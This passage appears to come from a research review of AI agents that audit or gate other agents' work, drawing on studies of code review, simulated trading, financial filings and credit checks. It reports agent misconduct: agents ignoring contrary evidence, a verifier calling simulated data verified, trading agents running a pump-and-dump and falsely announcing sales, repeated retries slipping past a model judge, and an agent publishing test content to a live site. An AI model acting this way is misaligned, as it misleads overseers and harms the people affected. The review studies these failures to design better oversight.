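People who worked with agents approved after a median of three minutes and two actions, and most of the work they approved failed at least one check. The teams of three people took much longer and also approved everything. The pass counts may be slightly too low, because the researchers re-marked the work later and couldn't fully recreate one type of test. The groups did different tasks, so readers can't use the table to rank them.

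In 32 survey responses from the three-person teams, participants blamed time pressure 17 times, information missing across roles 14 times, and missed verification only four times. Referring a payment to the household doesn't guarantee a better check than the auditor's, particularly if the screen shows a finished payment and an "approve" button.

TeamBench measured the verdicts of small models that newer ones have since overtaken. The verifiers worked in one pass, couldn't run tests and could disturb good work by asking for changes. Later studies remove some of these limits.

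### Evidence that nobody used

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, most of which were answering research questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Usually an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

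The errors typically began early, at a median of 18% of the way through a run. In ten runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled or substituted task, so the agents that answered never saw the real question. A verifier that has seen only that version of the task can check the answer without making a mistake and still approve one that doesn't answer the real question. The household's auditor should therefore read the original rules, not the planner's summary of them.

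The sample contains only failed runs, leaving out every run in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence, fixed the error and succeeded, so these percentages don't measure how often agents ignore such evidence in general. This also helps explain why none of the responses in 34 runs fully removed the error. A Claude model did all the labelling, and the study doesn't report how well its labels on the use of evidence agree with human ones. In the 88 runs where people had marked the decisive mistake, the model placed the origin of the error within one step of that mistake 59% of the time.

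Wang and colleagues judged that an independent reviewer reading the unused evidence could have found the error in 74% of the runs, more than any other control they considered. They didn't rerun the agents with such a reviewer. TeamBench suggests that many reviewers wouldn't have opened the evidence.

A simple search of the wider collection also found that a content filter crashed the coordinating agent in 26 of 58 runs of one system. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software then behaved like a gate that fails open, printing a final answer that no agent had produced.

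Wang's and Kim's teams both relate their results to a list of 14 ways in which groups of agents fail. The list comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), for which Cemri, Pan and colleagues studied about 1,600 records from seven systems. The failures fall into three groups. The first is flaws in the system's design, such as agents that ignore their role. The second is agents working at cross-purposes, for instance when one withholds information. The third is verification failures, with separate entries for stopping too early, checking too little and checking incorrectly.

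A label from this list describes a symptom and doesn't identify what the verifier should have checked. Wang and colleagues applied the label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs. The first error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, an invented fact in 16, a corrupted handover in six, a misread result in four and a faulty brief in two. Each type of error needs its own remedy. An auditor can expose an invented balance by asking the bank, but it needs the account holder's original instruction to expose a corrupted handover.

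### Ten recent models reviewing finished code

In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Amazon researchers Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested much stronger reviewers, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. They gave ten models long series of programming requests from real projects and checked each result with hidden tests. They then collected 1,090 wrong results that a model had submitted as finished and paired each with a correct result from the same model for the same request. All ten models reviewed both sets of results without being told their source, and they could write and run their own tests.

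On average, the reviewers were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven models were lenient and accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong code. The three OpenAI models were strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Opus 5.5 did best, accepting 77% of the wrong code and rejecting 8% of the correct code. If 40 of 1,000 payments were bad, an auditor with those rates would stop about nine of them and hold up 75 good ones. With GPT-6 Astra's rates, it would stop about 24 bad ones and hold up 561 good ones.

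The reviewers were also worse at catching their own mistakes than those of other models. The OpenAI models accepted 68% to 82% of their own wrong code but only 37% to 52% of other models'. Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. This is more direct evidence of shared blind spots than correlations on exam questions, because agents actually made these mistakes and failed to notice them. Using a different model as the auditor would help here, though it would still miss many errors.

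This test may have been harder than checking a payment. Each wrong result had already passed its author's own checks, so the easy errors were gone. That is a fair test of an auditor, which sees only what the executor proposes. But reviewers also lacked some of the information that the hidden tests relied on. In one case, a project's visible tests were out of date, and an agent changed correct code to satisfy them, which broke a feature from an earlier request. A reviewer running the same visible tests would have seen them all pass. R1 is easier to check than most programming requests if the auditor has the right balance and a complete list of bills.

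Cuadron and Gupta also measured how much a correct rejection helps. When they told five models only that verification had failed, the models repaired 29% to 45% of their mistakes in one attempt. For two of the models, naming the failing test raised the repair rate from about 30% to 46% or 47%. Repeating the bare rejection took about three rounds to reach the same rate. These messages came from the hidden tests, so the results show that accurate, specific objections help, but not that a model reviewer can supply them. For the household, "the April 3 premium would leave $7,800 in checking" is likely to lead to a better second proposal than "blocked".

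Occasional false alarms did little harm. In a trial with two models, randomly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered the share of completed projects by at most two percentage points, because the agents nearly always left their correct work intact or changed it harmlessly. Rejecting half of the correct submissions removed most of the benefit of rejecting faulty ones.

### Reviewers that improved the work

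*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest success for a separate reviewer. The study compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models. In the most successful group, a cheap model from the Qwen family acted as critic. The critic started with a fresh context, read the task and the agent's changes, and ran its own checks in the live workspace. It couldn't edit anything, but it returned its findings to the agent for repair.

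| | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a separate critic | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points |
| Cost compared with no added check | 1.13 to 1.25 times | 1.00 to 1.04 times |
| Gain when the agent rechecked its own finished work | 0.7 to 6.0 points | −0.5 to 6.2 points |

Runs with self-checks that rejected the agent's work outright and sent it back cost roughly 1.5 to 1.8 times as much as runs with no added check. These checks could also do damage. One agent, asked to recheck a website it had set up, published test content to the live site and left it there. A payment agent would make the same kind of mistake if it tested a transfer by sending one.

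In one of the critic's successes, an agent had written a search pattern for log files, tested it and declared the job done. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the internet address, and the pattern missed it. The agent then fixed the pattern and passed.

The reviewers in the Amazon study could run tests too, so access to tools doesn't explain the whole difference. The reviewers also had different tasks in the two studies. Cuadron and Gupta scored a verdict on each piece of code, so every wrong rejection counted against the reviewer. The critic in the other study only had to find a case that failed, and the agent could reproduce the failure before changing anything. If the critic was wrong, the agent could do a little extra work and leave its solution unchanged. A model that is unreliable at accepting or rejecting code can therefore still be useful for finding failures. TeamBench's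 verifiers had a harder job because they had to give a verdict without the tools to support an objection.

Each benchmark in the critic study had only about 30 tasks, and the gains varied widely between models. The results also do not clearly support using a critic from another company. On Terminal-Bench, the two Qwen agents gained the most from the Qwen critic (about 15 and 10 points on average), while on SWE-bench Verified an agent from Moonshot AI gained the most (about 17 points).

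Adding a second reviewer doesn't help if the reviewers agree without challenging each other. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 105 programming tasks. The model solved 77% alone, 77% with one separate reviewer and 75% with two. The rate rose to 87% when another agent challenged the review before the programming agent acted on it. That design could run for several rounds, so some of the gain may come from extra computing.

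Qiu and Gill tested the same design on 100 real code changes, comparing its comments with those of human reviewers. At first it did worse than a single reviewer agent. In one case, the challenger raised a genuine bug, the reviewer confidently dismissed it without citing any code, and the challenger gave in. The researchers then required both agents to cite specific lines of code in their objections and replies. The design's score, which rewards finding the human reviewers' concerns without adding spurious ones, rose from 0.457 to 0.533, compared with 0.495 for the single agent. The researchers found the problem and tested the remedy on the same changes, so the improvement may be smaller on other code.

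*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that a reviewer's independence comes from the evidence it examines and the task it receives, and that a separate role is not enough. For the household, this means asking the auditor to look for a bill missing from the executor's list instead of confirming R1 from that list.

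## Evidence from financial systems

Most of the experiments on verifiers involved code. The financial studies below cover trading, company accounts and credit applications. Several test part of a system with an auditor between an executor and a household's bank account, but none tests the whole system.

### A gate on a simulated exchange

For *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) built a virtual cryptocurrency exchange and had ten agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, trade on it. The agents could trade bitcoin and two other established coins at prices replayed from past markets. They could also send messages and create new tokens, whose prices depended on the agents' own trading. Each agent had a role, such as a "whale" with $500,000, a promoter with $20,000 or one of three small investors with $10,000 each.

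The researchers ran the exchange eight times, for 72 rounds each. In four of the runs, a model judge screened requests before they reached the exchange. It could allow a request, block it, or flag it and still let it through. The judge received the request, part of the agent's memory, up to five of that agent's earlier messages and some hints from fixed rules. It had no access to other agents' messages.

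The judge reviewed 5,435 requests and labelled 2,878 of them suspect. It blocked 503 of the suspect requests (17.5%), flagged 2,109 and allowed 266.

| Judge's label | What it means | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump-and-dump | talking up an asset, then selling it to the people who believed the talk | 452 | 45.8% |
| Liquidity exploitation | cashing out of a token in a way that leaves others unable to sell | 509 | 27.1% |
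| Deceptive messaging | misleading other traders | 156 | 12.8% |
| Coordinated manipulation | several agents acting on a shared plan | 961 | 11.2% |
| Wash trading | trading with oneself to fake activity | 745 | 4.0% |
| Spoofing or front-running | placing sham orders, or trading ahead of someone else's order | 55 | 0% |

A request by a token's creator to sell a large holding looks suspicious on its own. Coordination between agents is harder to recognise, because it requires comparing several agents' messages, holdings and later trades.

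### The MOON token

One scheme from a run with the gate shows how this works in practice. The agents called themselves GoldenWhale, CryptoGuru and HappyTrader:

| Round | Event | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GoldenWhale creates a token called MOON, keeps 35 million units and privately asks CryptoGuru to promote it | flag |
| 2 | CryptoGuru buys some, publicly predicts that the price will rise three to five times, and privately plans to sell in round 5 | flag |
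| 2 | HappyTrader buys 1.77 million units, citing CryptoGuru's analysis | allow |
| 3 | GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru each try to sell | block |
| 3 | HappyTrader sells half | flag |
| 49–52 | GoldenWhale tries to sell four more times | block |
| 53 | GoldenWhale tries again, and its whole holding is gone by the end of the round | flag |

The gate issued verdicts only on trades, not on messages. After the blocks in round 3, GoldenWhale and CryptoGuru both falsely announced that they had sold. HappyTrader responded by selling half its holding.

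The request in round 53 was the same type of trade as the four before it, but this time the judge only flagged it. Repeated attempts can get past any judge that treats each one as new. If a judge blocks a bad request 90% of the time and its verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts gets through is 1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 41%. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a blocked request on record so that suspicion carries over to retries and related accounts. The household's gate could send any second attempt at a blocked payment to the household instead of back to the judge. A cumulative limit on the household's own account would also catch some repeated attempts, but it can't detect a plan carried out across several accounts.

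The household is most like HappyTrader, whose purchase the judge allowed. Nothing in the request was improper, but the purchase cost about $4,000, or 40% of HappyTrader's starting money, for a token that was one round old. A concentration limit like R4 would have stopped it without anyone having to detect a scheme. HappyTrader happened to do well, and its cash rose by about $4,100 in the round when it sold half its tokens. Li and colleagues do not claim that anyone lost money.

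### Why the block rates are not detection rates

The same judge labelled the requests and decided which to block, and nobody separately established which were manipulative, so the 45.8% in the table does not measure the share of all pump-and-dumps that the gate caught. A manipulative request that the judge mistook for a harmless one is missing from the 2,878, and an innocent sale that it blocked as a pump-and-dump raises the block rate.

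The experiment also does not show how often trading agents cheat, because the researchers told them to. They instructed the whale to launch a token (giving MOON as an example), recruit the promoter, attract small investors and plan an exit. The agents chose the wording, the timing and the individual trades.

When prices were rising, GoldenWhale's portfolio gained 5.2% and 8.5% in the two runs with the gate, and 28.0% and 65.1% in the two without it. The market maker, which had the same starting capital, gained 6.3% and 11.1% with the gate and lost 15.7% and 34.3% without it. This is consistent with the gate keeping GoldenWhale from profiting at others' expense. However, there were only two runs of each kind, and the agents' ranking in one run barely predicted their ranking in its repeat (correlations between −0.03 and 0.21). Li and colleagues don't treat the difference as an effect of the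 gate.

### Self-correction on company filings

Errors are easier to count when agents extract figures from company filings, because the right answers are known. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing*, Kulkarni and Kulkarni (2026) compared four ways of arranging agents on 10,000 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The agents had to find 25 facts in each filing, such as revenue, the size of the board and the chief executive's pay. The study used five models, all from 2024.

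One arrangement was a self-correcting loop. Its verifier checked the format of each value, tested whether related figures agreed (assets should equal liabilities plus equity) and looked for supporting text in the filing. Failed checks went back for correction, up to three times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best results:

| Arrangement | F1 | Filings with every fact right | Cost per filing | Median time |
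|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | 0.903 | 64.8% | $0.187 | 39 seconds |
| Parallel agents | 0.914 | 67.2% | $0.221 | 21 seconds |
| Supervisor and workers | 0.929 | 71.8% | $0.261 | 46 seconds |
| Self-correcting loop | 0.943 | 75.8% | $0.430 | 74 seconds |

F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when agents report wrong values or miss right ones. The loop cost 2.3 times as much as the pipeline. It produced four more fully correct filings per hundred than the supervisor, at about $4.20 for each additional correct filing. That is cheap if a wrong figure leads to a bad payment. However, almost a quarter of the loop's filings still contained at least one error.

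The loop seems to have introduced some new errors. Kulkarni and Kulkarni classified a sample of 125 errors from the pipeline and another 125 from the loop. Unit mistakes, such as reading thousands as millions, fell from 14.7% of errors in the pipeline to 4.2% in the loop, while the share caused by ambiguous wording in the filing rose from 3.0% to 39.3%. The loop removed only about two-fifths of all errors, too few to explain that rise, so mistakes over ambiguous wording must have become several times more common. Kulkarni and Kulkarni explain that the loop could switch back and forth between two readings and settle on the less likely one. By the same logic, repeated review should help with the subtraction in R1 but could make decisions under R5 ("nothing risky") worse.

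These figures are less exact than they look. Each error in a sample of 125 accounts for 0.8%, so every share should be a multiple of 0.8%, but many of the published shares aren't. The study's headline claim is also inconsistent with its own table. The claim is that a cheaper version of the supervisor arrangement achieves 89% of the loop's improvement at 1.15 times the pipeline's cost. In the table, that version has an F1 of 0.924 and costs $0.148, which is about half of the loop's improvement at 0.79 times the pipeline's cost.

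On a fixed set of computers, the review loop's F1 also fell as volume rose, from 0.943 at 1,000 filings a day to 0.871 at 100,000, the worst of the four arrangements. It fell because time limits cut the loop's corrections short. A payment gate that fails open has the same weakness, since it lets payments through when a check doesn't finish.

### An outdated policy

A careful reviewer can still enforce the wrong rule. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that check the identity of applicants for a US consumer credit product. An orchestrator has other agents verify documents, fetch credit records, apply the policy on direct bank transfers and decide whether an applicant needs extra verification.

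Before the agents were introduced, staff and fixed rules handled about 100 cases a day, and a typical case took two to three days. With the agents, about four in five cases finished on the same day. Human reviewers handled the rest within a week. The paper, written by employees of a consulting firm, doesn't give the number of wrong decisions, and the underlying records are confidential.

The most consequential failure came from an outdated rule, not from an attacker or faulty reasoning. The compliance team dropped the extra verification for applicants above a certain credit score. The new policy document arrived, but nobody had yet approved it for the store from which the agents read their rules. The agents therefore kept applying the old policy and put customers through checks they no longer needed. Neither the agents nor the monitoring software noticed, and internal audit eventually found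 the problem. The study describes the approval step in one place as the cause of the delay and in another as a remedy that came afterwards, but in both accounts the store held the old rule.

An auditor agent that read the same store would have fetched the same old policy, confirmed that it called for extra verification in the applicant's case, and wrongly approved the step. An auditor running on another vendor's model would have done the same, as with the day-old price feed.

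Guda and colleagues also prove that their audit procedure passes a case exactly when five conditions hold, including that the agents used a currently approved policy. The proof assumes the store's record of approvals is correct. The old policy was still the approved one, so a case decided under it could have passed the audit.

The household could create this problem by changing a rule. Suppose it raises the floor in R1 from $8,000 to $9,000, but the software keeps using $8,000 until the household confirms the translation. A $1,200 transfer from a balance of $9,500 would leave $8,300, which is below the new floor, but the executor and auditor would both accept it. Guda and colleagues suggest that the software should refer the affected cases to a person when a newer rule has arrived but nobody has approved it, and that would work here too.

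The same system had two other problems that an auditor could easily miss. At first, the logs of the agents' tool calls didn't include a case number, so nobody could reliably trace a decision back to the checks behind it. Fixing this meant changing every tool. Roughly one in nine applicants could never enter the automated process because they had only one working contact channel, and the product required both a phone number and an email address. A count of false rejections based on the agents' decisions would leave these applicants out.

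### How well agents audit accounts

Two benchmarks test how well agents audit past records. *Herculean* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used 67 cases from 50 company filings. In each case, the agent had to find a reported figure and recalculate it from the underlying figures. The best of 30 combinations of model and agent software got both numbers right in 54.7% of cases. The software made a large difference, with DeepSeek-V3.2 scoring 15.9% in one agent program and 46.8% in another.

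Agents score higher when given suitable code. In *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 known inconsistencies in filings. For example, a company might report total assets of 100 when its current assets (60) and other assets (45) add up to 105. Two junior auditor agents investigated each case with tools that fetched the figures and ran fixed checks. If they disagreed, a senior agent had them look again. All three agents used the same model.

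| Method | Both figures right |
|---|---|
| One agent with the same tools (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 68.6% |
| Fixed checks with no language model | 86.7% |
| Three auditor agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 87.7% |
| Three auditor agents (GPT-6.1 Sol) | 84.0% |
| Three auditor agents (Qwen3.6-27B) | 78.0% |

Most of the accuracy came from the fixed checks in the code. Compared with those checks alone, the Sonnet team got 11 more cases right and one more wrong. Three of the six models tested did worse than the fixed checks alone. When the researchers removed the checks on a sample of 300 cases, accuracy fell from 83.3% to 23.3% for the GPT-6.1 Sol team and from 88.7% to 62.0% for the Sonnet team.

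A model was more useful where the code had gaps. With a deliberately narrower version of one check, the Sonnet team scored 69.7% when it had to follow the code and 84.3% when it could also report violations the code had missed. Letting Qwen3.6-27B do the same lowered its score from 68.3% to 59.7%. Completing the check raised the Sonnet team's score to 86.7%, slightly higher than with its own judgement. This suggests that the household should first turn as many rules as possible into code, then use a strong model to look for violations the code doesn't cover.

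The benchmark also shows signs of shared blind spots. The junior auditors running on Sonnet disagreed in only 8 of the 1,000 cases, although the final answer was wrong in 123. This is partly because Wang and colleagues compared only the juniors' verdicts and cited rules, while many of the mistakes were in the figures.

The other sign comes from a test of four coding agents on 100 harder cases. The agents ran on models from four developers, and the models included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Access to the checking tools raised their scores by 8 to 12 points, to 91% for Opus 5.5 and 93% for GPT-6 Astra. But none of the four solved any of the seven cases in which figures broken down into categories had to match a total. Those seven were the only errors GPT-6 Astra made with the tools. If Opus 5.5 had checked GPT-6 Astra's work by solving the cases again, it would have had no correct answer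 to compare on any of the seven, though two different wrong answers might have revealed a problem. Because every agent failed these cases, the tools or the wording of the task could also be at fault.

Every case in AUDITFLOW contained a violation, so an auditor that always reported one would have gotten every verdict right. The benchmark therefore can't measure how often these auditors would report violations in correct accounts.

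### Trading with and without a check

Developers of trading systems often test a component by removing it and replaying the same market, as FinCon did with its risk alert. In several of these tests, the system earned more without its safeguard.

Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, ran a trading program in a simulated market with and without a limit on the size of each position. The return was higher without the limit, but the market rejected an average of 62.3 orders, compared with 22.0 with the limit. *TradingGroup* (Tian, Salim and Xue, 2025) describes a system that sells automatically when a loss or gain reaches a set threshold. On one stock, the version without this rule had the highest return.

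These results don't mean that the safeguards failed. Suppose the household's executor wants to put 20% of its portfolio into one company, and the auditor holds it to R4's limit of 5%. If the shares then rise by 30%, the auditor appears to have cost the household 4.5% of its portfolio. If they fall by 30%, it appears to have saved the same amount. The auditor did what the household asked in both cases, because the trade already breached R4 when the executor proposed it, whatever the market did next.

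Measures of risk can mislead as well. *LiveOption* (2026), a benchmark for agents that trade options, removed one kind of input at a time. Without data on how option prices respond to market changes, or price histories over several timescales, the agents traded 4.4 times per session instead of 29.5. Their largest fall from a peak shrank from 4.4% to 1.0% because they were hardly trading. An auditor that blocked nearly every trade would look just as prudent by this measure. When the agents lost the record of their own holdings, the largest fall grew from 4.4% to 12.4%, but the change in return was not statistically significant.

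Two further studies removed language-model agents from trading teams. *ContestTrade* (2025) took out a model judge that assesses the evidence for trading ideas but doesn't check a user's rules, and the Sharpe ratio (return relative to fluctuation) fell from 3.12 to 2.57. *Toward Expert Investment Teams* (2026) removed analyst agents one by one, and the Sharpe ratio rose in most cases. Removing the quantitative analyst raised it by between 0.20 and 0.48, from starting levels between 0.54 and 0.90. An extra agent can therefore help or hurt a trading team, but neither result measures how many rule breaches an auditor would stop.

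Xue also tested whether reports from a risk check improved the agents' later decisions. Agents received accurate reports, placebo reports or none. Accurate reports improved the returns of some models, but in other cases agents with placebo reports or none earned more over the short test. In a separate test with 51 stocks, language models produced plausible reasons for buying individual companies but did not account for some of the shares tending to move together. Fixed risk limits then cut those positions. A household with 4% of its investments in each of three similar banks would satisfy R4 but have the same problem.

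Evidence from live trading is rarer. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers six months of records from two groups of agents that managed money. The agents showed no skill at predicting whether prices would rise or fall, and the quality of the leading models' decisions was indistinguishable. A two-line rule that set exit prices in advance did better than every discretionary exit policy. The developers had planned but not yet added a risk check after each order, so the records can't show what such a check would have caught.

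### A planted-breach test

To measure an auditor's contribution, researchers need to know in advance which payments would break a rule. They could give the household's software a simulated bank account and plant traps in its data, each with a nearly identical case that is acceptable:

| Trap | Acceptable version |
|---|---|
| An annual premium is due in two days, but the executor sees only three months of payments | The same transfer, with no premium due |
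| The builder's invoice has a new account number | The household has confirmed the number by phone |
| A day-old share price hides a breach of R4 | The price is current and the purchase stays within 5% |
| The household has raised the floor in R1, but the rule store still has the old one | The floor hasn't changed |

The traps should be in the data, and the executor should decide what to propose, so that the auditors review mistakes the executor actually makes. The acceptable versions are just as important, because without them an auditor that blocks everything would score best.

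The executor would work through all the cases once, and the researchers would save its proposals. They would then give the same proposals to each kind of auditor: fixed code, a second prompt to the executor's model, a model from another vendor, and code combined with that other model. Sending the proposals straight to the simulated bank would show what happens with no auditor. A later round could let the executor respond to rejections, since an auditor that blocks a bad payment four times may still approve it on the fifth attempt.

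The researchers should report false acceptances and false rejections separately, and take both from the simulated bank's records instead of the agents' reports. Suppose 60 of 300 traps lead the executor to attempt a rule-breaking payment. If the second prompt stops 18 of these payments and the other vendor's model stops 30, their values of *c*, the share of rule-breaking payments stopped, are 30% and 50%. With 60 payments, each figure has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Giving every auditor the same payments helps because the researchers can examine the ones on which two auditors differ. Wang and colleagues used this comparison to determine that an advantage of 11 cases to one was unlikely to be due to chance.

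Even if the auditor caught every breach in 300 planted cases, its true miss rate could be as high as about 1%, by the 3/*n* rule that Lijo used. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases without a miss. The cases would also have to be varied, since 300 versions of the missing insurance premium would not test how the auditor handles a changed account number.
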